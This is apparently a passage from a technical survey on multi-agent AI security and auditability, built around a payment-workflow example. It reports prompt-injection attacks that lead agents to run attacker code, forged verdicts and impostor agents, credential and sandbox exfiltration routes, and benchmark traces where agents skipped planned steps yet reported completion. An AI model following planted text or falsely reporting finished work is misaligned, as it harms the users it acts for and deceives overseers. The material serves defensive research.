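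*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. It arranges the parties in five layers: the person who makes the request, the organisation that runs the system, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools and data sources. Agents that follow instructions planted in a tool or data source do so with the requester's authority. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but strangers can leave instructions there.

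Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs, one recording who passed authority to whom and the other recording where each piece of content came from. In the payment task, the authority graph looks fine because it runs from the clerk through the orchestrator to the email agent. The content graph runs from the attacker's invoice through the search agent's report to the orchestrator's request. Checking authority alone would let the message through, so they want the system to check both graphs at every tool call, when a decision has an effect outside the model.

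The problem was easier to solve in Hardy's compiler because the file name arrived in its own field, so a repaired compiler could check whether the customer was allowed to write to that file. An orchestrator receives a paragraph that mixes facts, requests and quotations, with no separate field to check.

### Planted text that led to code execution

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov measured how often such attacks succeed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025). They tested systems built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 families. The attacker supplied only content, such as a web page or a file, that an agent would read during an ordinary task. With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages made the system run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some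 combinations of model and orchestrator ran it in every trial.

The attacks also worked when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused harmful actions, probably because the work was divided among them. The agent that reads the page only has to describe it for the attack to proceed. The orchestrator then sees another agent's account of a problem and its solution, and the agent that runs code sees a routine request from its orchestrator. No agent sees both the suspicious source and the dangerous action, so a test that attacks each agent separately can miss the weakness.

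Results on newer models are mixed. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on the multi-agent AgentDojo, even without an added defence. But when Mallick and colleagues gave the attacker control of one sub-agent in Microsoft's AutoGen-based Magentic-One, most attacks succeeded even with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. A report from another agent looks less suspicious than an order on a web page. The newest models may have become better at resisting text planted in documents than at questioning reports from other agents, although the two studies used different tasks and attackers.

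### Why a written plan does not bind the orchestrator

Writing the plan first might seem to prevent this, since the plan for the payment task contains no step for announcing new bank details. In many frameworks, however, the plan is ordinary text in the model's context. It influences the orchestrator's next action in the same way as everything else in the context, including the latest report from a sub-agent. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, write the missing requirement as

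π̂ = π

where π is the sequence of steps the planner declared and π̂ is the sequence the agents carried out. They argue that current frameworks do not enforce it, and that the orchestrator accepts a report of completion without checking it against the plan.

Bappy and colleagues examined 147 traces (records of a run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and handovers) from TRAIL, a benchmark in which people have labelled the errors. In 56 of the traces (38.1%), agents skipped steps they had declared. In one of these, the agent's first search failed, it concluded that the compound it was looking for was diamond, and the trace contains no sign of steps 2 to 6. In a similar case, which the researchers counted under another heading, the agent planned four retrieval steps, carried out none, and answered from what it said it knew of the literature.

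The agents failed without being attacked, while working on GAIA and on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks. The records come from benchmark runs, not from systems in everyday use, although Bappy and colleagues call them "production traces". The 38.1% is therefore a rate of ordinary failure in one set of tests and does not indicate how often an attacker would succeed. It does show that those systems let an agent abandon its plan. An attacker who wants the payment agent to skip the register check may only have to convince it that the check has already happened.

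All 147 traces received a perfect security score under TRAIL's rubric. None of the runs included an attack, so the scores may have been correct, but Bappy and colleagues take them as evidence that existing evaluations can't detect the weakness.

They report conditions for "silent agent substitution", in which an impostor answers in place of the real agent, in 77 traces, but this count is also weaker than it looks. Their evidence is that agents repeated failed tool calls without checking whether the same endpoint answered. The rate was highest, at 83.9%, in the SWE-Bench runs, which used a single agent and so had no sub-agent to impersonate.

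To make a plan binding, a developer has to move it from the prompt into a program. The program releases each step when the previous one has finished, and rejects any final answer given before all steps are finished. It also needs evidence from outside the agent that each step was completed, such as the supplier register's log of which entries the spreadsheet agent looked up. Otherwise an agent can report "done" without doing the work, as malicious sub-agents could in Kaer. Requiring π̂ to equal the original π would rule out replanning, so a system that replans has to compare the run with the latest approved plan.

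### How far planted text travels

Bappy and colleagues also attacked a ten-agent pipeline of their own. An orchestrator and a planner assign work to two researchers, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer then checks compliance with the plan, a critic checks consistency, and a summariser and a validator complete the answer. The tests covered 1,080 attacked runs with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The ranges below span the three models.

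| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | The text passed through at least two handovers and no agent flagged it | 61–72% |
| False plans and forged verdicts | The orchestrator acted on them without verification | 79–83% |
| False signals that the work is complete | Compliance with the plan fell below 0.5 | 81–86% |
| Impostor agents | Later agents accepted and forwarded their output | 76–78% |

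Bappy and colleagues describe planted content as the most effective attack, although it has the lowest success rates in their results. The rates are a poor basis for ranking the attacks because each row defines success differently. The attacks also require different access, since planted content needs only a page or file that a researcher will fetch, while forged verdicts and impostors need a foothold inside the system.

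Planted content and forged verdicts passed through four to six handovers. The later agents rarely repaired the damage, even though three of them were meant to check the work. After a successful attack with planted content or false completion signals, the pipeline recovered a correct result less than 10% of the time, whichever model it used. The highest recovery rate for any attack was 22%. Extra reviewers at the end of a pipeline are therefore a weak defence against text that earlier agents have already accepted, because by then it looks like the system's own work.

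From these results, Bappy and colleagues conclude that the chance of a successful attack depends on the pipeline alone and not on the model. They support this with a formula:

S = Pr[B(m, e) = 0]

Here m is a message, e is the connection it travels along, and B is 1 if the message passes the relevant security check and 0 otherwise. They point out that the formula has no term for the model. But models write most of the messages, so changing the model changes which messages occur and how often they fail the check. GPT-5.5's results on the multi-agent AgentDojo also count against the claim. The experiment does support a narrower claim, that none of these three models was strong enough to make up for the missing checks.

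### Limiting each role and each step

Containment assumes that some agent will eventually follow planted text, and limits what can happen next. The oldest method is least privilege, which gives each component only the access that its own step needs. In the payment task, the limits could look like this:

| Step | Sub-agent | Access the step needs | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Read the invoice folder | Planted text in the report |
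| 2 | Spreadsheet | Read the selected invoices and write to one sheet | A false amount or account number |
| 3 | Spreadsheet | Read the purchase orders and supplier register, and add marks to the sheet | A mismatch without a mark |
| 4 | Email | Send that sheet to the payments desk | A misleading note with the sheet |
| 5 | Email | Send a standard notice to registered supplier addresses | A notice to the wrong supplier |

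Limits for each role are easier to manage than limits for each step, but looser. An email agent with one set of permissions for the whole run can write to the payments desk and to every supplier at any time. With limits for each step, it can't send anything before step 4, so it can't pass on the false bank details when the search agent first reports them. The attacker would have to get the details into the payment sheet, where step 3 may expose them, or into a note sent with the sheet. Fixing the note's wording in advance would also close the second route.

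Something other than the model has to enforce the limits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and SANS, a security training organisation, regard prompt instructions as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, which blocks everything an administrator has not expressly permitted. On its security blog, AWS recommends fixed rules outside the agent that govern which tools it can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. It says an attacker cannot bypass such rules by manipulating the model. This holds only if every action goes through them, and an attacker can still misuse whatever they permit.

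Permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. If the email agent is allowed to answer a supplier's questions about individual entries in the register, it could disclose the whole register one answer at a time, and a check applied to each message separately would pass them all. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such accumulation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

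### What isolation leaves open

Isolation puts each agent in its own environment, so that a compromised agent can't read another's files or memory. It complements least privilege but doesn't replace it. The attacks on IsolateGPT showed that isolation also needs barriers like ACE's, which control what text the planner can read.

The environments may also have gaps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to get data out of a code sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. The data left through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) mentions that the security company BeyondTrust found a similar gap in the sandbox's supposedly isolated mode. DNS lookups are easy to overlook because they seem routine, but any channel that can carry text out of the sandbox can also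 carry stolen data.

### What a signature proves

Agents can sign their messages. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed the message and nobody has changed it since. Signatures would expose most impostor agents and forged verdicts. They would also expose changes made to messages in transit, which occur in some of PEAR's attacks.

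A signature does not prove that the content is true or safe to follow. In the payment task, the search agent's signature would be valid even though its report included text copied from the attacker's invoice. Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether the system should allow it. The email agent may be able to verify that a request came from the orchestrator but not whether the clerk wanted it.

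To help against planted text, a message also has to record where each of its parts came from. The search agent's report could mark the amount and the claim about new bank details as coming from the invoice, so that the orchestrator's software would not accept either as an instruction. The surrounding program has to attach these marks, because a model that has followed planted text may also mislabel it. Summaries are harder to label. If a model writes one paragraph from three invoices and the supplier register, the only safe choice is to label every sentence with all four sources. Multi-CaMeL avoids part of the problem by sending values from tools separately from the instruction.

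Bappy and colleagues also suggest a quorum, in which several agents must agree before the orchestrator accepts a result. This helps when an attacker controls one agent, but much less when the attacker controls a web page, because two research agents that read the same page can agree on the same falsehood even if the attacker controls neither.

### Permitted transitions between agents

Another approach restricts which agent may run after which. Jha, Triedman and colleagues developed it in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2025) after finding that they could get past looser checks. Defences such as LlamaFirewall use a model to judge whether each call to an agent is relevant to the user's goal, and these checks failed even when advanced models made the judgement. Agent-E's planner similarly accepted inserted steps that matched the topic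 of the task. A malicious message about a supplier's new bank details is relevant to paying that supplier, so a relevance check could let it through.

Their defence, ControlValve, generates a graph of the permitted transitions between agents and enforces it during the run. Suppose the payment system also has an agent that runs code. With four sub-agents, there are 16 possible transitions, including transitions from an agent to itself. The five-step plan uses four of them: search to spreadsheet, spreadsheet to spreadsheet, spreadsheet to email, and email to email. If planted text causes the orchestrator to call the code agent, the call fails because the graph has no permitted transition to that agent.

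A false account number can travel through the planned transitions, from the search agent to the spreadsheet agent and then to the email agent. ControlValve therefore also generates rules for each call that restrict when and how an agent may run. These rules are harder to get right than the graph because they have to describe acceptable requests, not just name the agents.

In tests by Mallick and colleagues with GPT-5.6-Sol, attacks succeeded less than half as often against ControlValve as against Magentic-One, but ControlValve also completed far fewer tasks. The tests were hard on ControlValve because the attacker controlled a sub-agent and every task required replanning, which a graph fixed in advance handles badly. The gap in completed tasks should be smaller on routine work such as a weekly payment run, where the order of steps rarely changes.

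### Policies on where data came from

A policy can also restrict the data that goes into each action. Take a tool call a with arguments d₁ to dₖ. The system permits the call only if

origins(dᵢ) ⊆ P(a, i) for every argument i

where P(a, i) is the set of sources that the policy accepts for that argument. In the payment task, the account number may come only from the supplier register, and the address of the payments desk only from the company's settings. The amount may come from an invoice or a purchase order. The attacker's account number then can't enter the sheet, however many agents have repeated it, because its origin is still the invoice. ROPE and AgentFlow, two proposals from August 2026, use policies on the origin or flow of data.

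This covers the case that a transition graph misses, in which the false number comes from a forbidden source but takes a permitted route. But policies on data alone may allow an unnecessary call, such as a second copy of a genuine payment, if all its arguments come from acceptable sources. A developer who wants to prevent both problems needs both kinds of rule.

Origin labels tend to accumulate. Once an agent has read an invoice, everything it writes may depend on that invoice, and a strict policy will start to block useful work. This happened to CaMeL on ReplanInject. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether an amount is correct, since an honest supplier's amount also comes from an invoice. Catching a false amount requires the comparison with the purchase order.

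### What several defences achieve together

In a September 2026 test on a six-agent system, four defences together cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%, a reduction of about 87%. If the defences worked independently and were equally effective, each would need to stop only about 39% of the attacks that reached it to produce this result. But defences may not be independent, since two filters that look for the same suspicious phrases will tend to miss the same attacks.

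A 4.2% success rate is about one success in 24 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 16 malicious invoices would have an even chance of at least one working. When an attacker can retry with almost no effort, limiting what a compromised agent can do matters more than lowering the success rate by the last few percentage points.

A filter for malicious prompts can still be worth having. Unit 42 attacked a demonstration application in which a supervisor agent directed three collaborators. The application was built in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building with AI models. The researchers got instructions through to the collaborators they chose and triggered actions there. Amazon suggested turning on Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped all of the attacks. An attacker who keeps rewording the text until it gets through would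 be harder to stop than one team's attacks on a demonstration.

### How one broad role exposed every agent

Research published by Zenity Labs in October 2026 showed how attackers can exploit an agent whose permissions are too broad. In Amazon's cloud, a role determines what a program may do, and temporary credentials let the program use that role. KIberblick's *AgentCorruption* (2026), an account of the research in a German technology publication, reports that one chat message was enough to make a public AgentCore agent reveal its credentials. The attacker needed only access to the chat, and the credentials also worked outside Amazon's agent platform.

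The default role was not tailored to the agent that used it. It covered AgentCore resources throughout the same account and region, so anyone with the credentials of one agent could:

- find the other agents and download their program files, including source code;
- call internal agents that the owner had never meant to make public;
- read users' private conversations and change what agents remembered;
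- obtain stored keys for other services that the agents used.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, but the role attached to the stolen credentials gave the researchers access to the other agents from outside. They did not have to break out of the first agent's machine or persuade a second agent to trust the first. Signed messages between agents, transition graphs and origin labels would not have stopped them from using the credentials directly. A narrow role would have limited the damage to the first agent and whatever it legitimately had access to.

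Unit 42 had reported a closely related problem to Amazon in November 2025. AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up a new agent automatically, created roles with access to other agents across the account. One of the permissions let an agent call any code interpreter in the account. Each interpreter acted with its own permissions rather than the calling agent's, so an agent with little access could use an interpreter that had more, a flaw known as a confused deputy.

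The toolkit's design also relied on keeping each memory's identifier secret. An attacker needed the identifier to read or change another agent's memory, but could find it in that agent's program files, which the same role allowed the attacker to download. The combination of two permissions that each looked limited gave the attacker full access.

Amazon told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. This may explain why, according to KIberblick, Amazon disputed that Zenity had found a vulnerability and a spokesperson described the research as showing "expected and documented behavior". But a warning is a weak control when the automatic setup creates a broad role that the developer has to replace. AWS recommends fixed limits on what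 each agent can reach, but its default did not provide them.

Zenity reported the access to credentials to Amazon in December 2025 and the broad role in January 2026. In February, Amazon made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents, and in April it closed the first report as "informative". The role was still unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, the role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve secrets from Amazon's Secrets Manager, and Amazon had narrowed other permissions too. Spcnet.it found no reports of real attacks using the flaw.

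The default mattered so much because it let one compromised agent expose every other agent in the region. Suppose a company runs ten public agents and 40 internal ones in one region, and each public agent independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year. With separate, narrow roles, an average of 0.5 agents would be compromised each year. With the shared role, the chance that all 50 are exposed in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding another public agent also raises the risk for every internal agent, even if they never exchange messages.

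Narrowing the role does not undo changes an attacker has already made. Zenity's researchers made other agents follow outside instructions in later conversations by adding entries to their long-term memory. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but the entries remain until someone finds and deletes them.

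## What must be recorded to reconstruct a run

The day after a payment run, a supplier reports that its money has not arrived. The payments desk confirms that it paid the invoice, but to an account the company has never used before. The clerk had asked the agent only to pay the invoices due that week, so somebody has to work out how the wrong account number got into the payment sheet.

The account number may have come from a false invoice, the spreadsheet agent may have misread a genuine one, or someone may have edited the sheet before it reached the desk. The check against the supplier register may have missed the mismatch, or a revised plan may have omitted the check. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the account number at every stage, every version of the plan, the result of the register check and the name of whoever authorised the run. The investigator also needs reason to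 believe nobody has changed the records since.

Ordinary logs rarely contain all of this. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that logs typically record an event such as "payment executed" without connecting it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task was delegated.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence.

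Their central claim is that an agent system cannot be accountable without being auditable. This is close to true by definition, because they require the auditor to reach a verdict from the system's own record. A real investigator can also use outside evidence, such as the company's bank statement, but that only shows where the money went. The investigator still needs the agent's record to find out why it went there.

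They write the auditor's verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

and attach one condition to each part:

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Question about the wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | The record is detailed enough to reconstruct each action | Which account number did the email agent send? |
| c, the context | The record covers the whole run | Did the plan change along the way? |
| ν, compliance | An auditor can decide from the record whether the system followed each rule | Did the sheet go out without the register check? |
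| r, responsibility | The record connects each action to everyone behind it | Which agents passed the number on, and for whom? |
| σ, integrity | The record has protection against later changes | Could someone have edited the log overnight? |

A log can list every action and still be of little use. Suppose an investigator needs five fields to reconstruct a step: the tool, time, arguments, result and caller. If the log includes all five steps of the payment plan but only the tool and time for each, its coverage is 5/5 and its fidelity, the average share of needed fields it preserves, is 2/5. The investigator learns that the email agent sent something at 14:02 but not what it sent.

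To cover the whole run, a log must record retries, approvals and handovers as well as completed actions. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was routine or a way around the policy. Gaps are also ambiguous, since a missing approval can mean either that nobody approved the action or that the logging tool doesn't record approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell these cases apart.

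### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

An auditor who checks a rule against a record can reach three results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough to decide. Let F be the set of fields that the rule requires, and let R be the set of fields that the record preserves about the relevant steps. The auditor can decide only if

F ⊆ R

Suppose the company forbids sending a payment sheet before comparing it with the supplier register. If the logging format has no field for register lookups, the investigator cannot check whether the agent followed this rule, however many entries the log contains.

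The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A log might preserve the lookup for one supplier and lose it for another, so the field appears in R but the second payment remains undecidable. The condition also needs qualifying for conditional rules, where a missing field may leave only some payments undecidable. If payments above $5,000 require a manager's approval, an auditor can clear a $200 payment from the amount alone, so a missing approval field makes the rule undecidable only for payments above $5,000.

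All this applies to rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues leave out rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

### Four levels of protection for the record

Nian and colleagues rate a record's integrity from 0 to 3. Two of the levels use hashes, short codes that are computed from data and change if the data changes.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
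|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | Nothing ties an entry to its original content |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry includes the hash of the previous one | Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes |
| 3 | Signed: a digital signature covers each entry or group of entries | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

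The weaknesses at levels 2 and 3 matter most when the company that runs the agent is under suspicion. If it holds both the log and the key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. Regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside party makes this detectable, because the rewritten log would no longer match the deposited hash.

Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful but do not, on their own, give third parties proof that the agent cannot later deny. They therefore treat the store of audit records as separate from the agent, but also allow each agent to run its own store if the auditor trusts its operator. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a proposal for an audit log, is stricter because the platform that operates the log signs the entries, which prevents an agent from forging its own trail. This helps an outside supplier less if one company operates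 both the agent and the log.

A signature on a log can reveal only changes made after signing. If the company signs the payment log the morning after the run, the signature cannot show whether anyone changed the log overnight.

### How far current systems fall short

Nian and colleagues have only indirect evidence of how auditable current systems are. They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects with a program called Agent Audit, which reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue, plausibly, that a system with such basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not measure logging.

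The count may also include many false positives, since only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

There is more direct evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. Aegis, another of the group's programs, intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's policies before it runs, and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay unless a call had to wait for human approval. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

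Aegis records the agent that made the call but not the full chain of agents behind it, so in the payment case its log might end at the email agent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet audited a deployed system end to end.

### A record for each handover

The simplest place to capture the missing chain is the handover between agents. Eight fields are enough for the payment task. Suppose that the planner revised the plan during the run, and that the fourth record describes the orchestrator asking the email agent to send the sheet:

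| Field | Entry in record 4 |
|---|---|
| Caller | The orchestrator |
| Receiver | The email agent |
| Parent step | Record 3, in which the spreadsheet agent filled in the sheet |
| Plan version | 2 |
| Authority used | Permission to send this sheet to the payments desk, under the clerk's request in record 1 |
| Inputs | The payment sheet produced in record 3 |
| Output | The email with the sheet attached |
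| Outcome | The mail server accepted the message at 14:02 |

The parent steps connect the email to the clerk who made the request. They lead from record 4 to record 3, then to record 2, in which the search agent found the invoices, and then to record 1, the clerk's request.

The inputs show where the account number came from. The sheet came from record 3, which used an invoice found in record 2, and that invoice arrived from an outside address.

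The plan versions explain the missing check. Record 2 belongs to version 1, which includes the comparison with the supplier register, while records 3 and 4 belong to version 2, which omits it. The planner therefore dropped the comparison after the search agent returned its results. Without the version field, the log would show that no comparison took place, but not whether the plan had ever included one.

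As with origin labels, software outside the model has to fill in these fields. The recorded outcome should come from the mail server, not the email agent.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with some of the same information. Each record must identify the agent and its software version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and must include the hash of the previous record. However, the required parent field refers to whichever record came immediately before, and if two sub-agents work in parallel, that record may be unrelated to the current one. No required field holds the plan version or identifies the person who made the request, so a developer would have to add both.

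The format is more demanding about timing, because a record written after an action can document the result but can't prove that anyone checked the action first. Sharif requires the system to record a refusal or a referral to a human before the action could have run. High-risk systems must also record every action that changes something outside the agent before it could have run. A separate record of the result is still useful, because without it an investigator knows that the system allowed the action but not what the outcome was. The label that marks a record as written beforehand is only a claim by whatever wrote it, but a timestamp from an outside authority can support it.

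### Handovers between companies

Within one company, a shared log can hold all the handover records. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider a harder case. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents made the mistake, but each company can see only its own part of the transaction.

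One proposed solution is to attach an "audit context" to every request. It contains an identifier for the whole task, references to earlier events, the party that is acting and the party it acts for. The user's software, the agents and the outside services each keep their own records, which an auditor can later join using the shared identifiers. Every company involved must pass the context on and keep its records, or the chain will have a gap.

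Surapani and colleagues describe several ways to sign such a chain. In one, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, the system records the user's authorisation at the start of a session, and each agent adds a signed entry when it passes the task on. An auditor can verify the chain offline with the issuer's public key and the session identifier.

A fully signed chain, like signed messages between agents, does not show that the user wanted the result. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot close this gap. Closing it requires human approval of important actions, or proof that the action necessarily falls within the original request.

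### Valid credentials with no trail to a person

An agent's call can pass every security check even when no one can tell whose request it served. Suppose the email agent logs in to the mail server with its own account and handles hundreds of tasks a day. The server can verify the agent's identity, but its log does not identify the clerk or the payment task. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one without credentials, because it looks legitimate.

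They give three reasons why the trail tends to break in multi-agent systems. Different agents log events in different formats and places, intermediate agents may drop or summarise the original request, and some logs may be gone by the time an investigator needs them. Stored memory makes the last problem worse, since planted text can affect a run long after the agent read it. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days but the agent keeps its notes for a year, an investigator may find the harmful note but not the document it came from.

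In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, only 28% of organisations said they could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". Surapani and colleagues cite this as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, but the figure also counts tracing to a system, so the share that can trace them to a person may be lower.

Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The survey collected 285 self-reported responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the figure is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That doesn't follow, because an organisation with one untraceable environment would not count as able to trace actions across all its environments,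 even if most of its agents were traceable.

### Recording what influenced what

A list of handovers shows the order of events, but the investigator also wants to know which events influenced later ones. PROV-DM, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for this kind of provenance. It describes things, activities and the parties responsible for them, and links them with relations such as "used", "was generated by" and "acted on behalf of". In the payment task, the copying step used the invoice and generated the sheet. The email agent acted on behalf of the orchestrator, which acted on behalf of the clerk, and these two relations form the delegation chain.

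Not all such links are equally reliable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, distinguish them by where they came from:

- The agent's software logs some links directly, such as the fact that the spreadsheet agent read a certain invoice.
- A person or model infers others afterwards, such as the conclusion that text in the invoice made the planner drop the register check. Testing this may require running the task again without that text.
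- The agent declares others itself, for example by stating that it skipped the check because another agent had already done it. These are the weakest, since an agent's stated reason may not be what determined its action.

A claim that a particular agent caused the wrong payment is usually an inference, because even a perfect log records only what the search agent sent, not what would have happened if it had sent something else. Signing the log protects the recorded events from change but does not make inferences from them correct.

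The survey finds three main gaps. Few systems use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as both debugging and security. None of the 25 benchmark entries tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results through memory to final answers, outside effects and repairs. Almost no work reports traces protected against tampering. Wang and colleagues also find no common format that covers requests, documents, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes in the outside world, so developers can't easily compare or join traces from different systems.

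Wang and colleagues found these gaps in a selected set of works. They started from 15 publications and followed citations, and no second person independently checked their classifications. A system may also protect its traces without its paper mentioning it. Aegis shows that signed traces are practical, even if few developers report using them.

### When only the final text remains

People often copy an agent's answer into an email or report without the log. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to identify which agent wrote each part of such a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities with which its model chooses words. An auditor who has all the keys slides a window along the text, scores how well the words in it match each agent's key, and looks for the points where the best-matching agent changes.

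In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, instead of using hidden marks, assigned 72.9% to 76.6% correctly. Marking the text had no clear effect on accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics, but the researchers tested this with only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

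The method was less successful at identifying the agent responsible for a failure. When the researchers removed all agent names from transcripts of failed runs, the marks helped identify the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% without them. The latter is a weak baseline because those transcripts contained no names to choose from. With the names in place, the same procedures were right 33% to 54% of the time, so the marks only partly made up for the missing names.

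This method works only if every agent marks its text while writing it and the auditor has a registry of the keys. The company also needs control over how the model chooses words, which it may not have if it uses a provider's model over the internet. The method's designers assumed that the agents were honest and did not test it against an attacker who removes or forges the marks. Heavy rewriting also weakens the marks, so a final agent that summarises the others' work could erase most of the evidence.

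The method would probably help little with the wrong payment. An account number leaves the model no choice of words, so it can't carry a mark. A mark in a longer passage might show that the search agent wrote it, but not that the agent copied the claim from an invoice. If a log omitted a fact and the surviving text contains no trace of it, no later analysis can recover it.

### Logging standards for agents

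There is no finished common standard for recording what agents do. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, is developing common names for agent steps, model calls and tool calls, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article by the software company TrueFoundry, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Common names make it easier to combine logs from different products, but they do not protect the logs from tampering.

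The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is broader. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes it as covering the common capabilities, requirements and information model for logging events in AI systems. A related European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. According to the German technology association VDE, this draft covers how to choose which events to log based on their risk, and what to log for monitoring after a product is on the market. Smith (2026) reported on 5 June in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage.

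The proposals by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz, like AGTP-LOG, are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. The three drafts also differ on who should write the record. Sharif's format allows the agent to record its own actions, whereas under AGTP-LOG only the log's operator signs entries. A company that builds its logging around one of these drafts may have to change its system later.

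### The cost in privacy and storage

A complete record of the payment run would contain every supplier's bank details, the amounts the company pays and possibly information about the agents' credentials. Surapani and colleagues warn that such logs are valuable targets for attackers.

Sharif's format stores hashes of inputs and outputs to keep raw personal data out of the record. An investigator can then confirm that a saved invoice is the one the agent read, but cannot recover the account number from the hash alone. The company still has to keep the original separately, preferably where fewer people can read it.

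Hashes also protect short values poorly. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

People can have a legal right to have their data erased, but removing an entry breaks a hash chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted content with a "tombstone", a record that keeps the chain intact. A hash of the original content can still prove that it existed, but the investigator can no longer read it. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that removing sensitive data may remove what an auditor would need to check. They suggest signing the structure of a trace, meaning its events, links and order, without revealing the contents. This would expose a missing or reordered step while keeping the bank details private.

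Full inputs also take up a lot of space. Sharif recommends keeping each record under 64 kilobytes and requires validators to reject any above 256. At about four characters per token, a context of 200,000 tokens is roughly 800 kilobytes, which exceeds both limits. A run with 50 such model calls would produce about 40 megabytes of inputs, mostly repeated text. Storing each document once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of the repetition.

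Searching the records can cost more than storing them, since a single run may involve dozens of calls and thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues mention the option of keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. This is risky because the cause of a harmful action often lies in a step that looked harmless. For example, reading an invoice seems low-risk and sending a payment sheet seems high-risk, but a log that kept full records only of the sending would lose the attacker's text in the invoice.

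## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A complete record of a failed run can hold hundreds of steps, and several may look wrong. Some errors do no harm because a later agent corrects them, and others only repeat an earlier agent's mistake. Failure attribution has to identify the agent and step that made the difference between failure and success.

### Two rules that can name different agents

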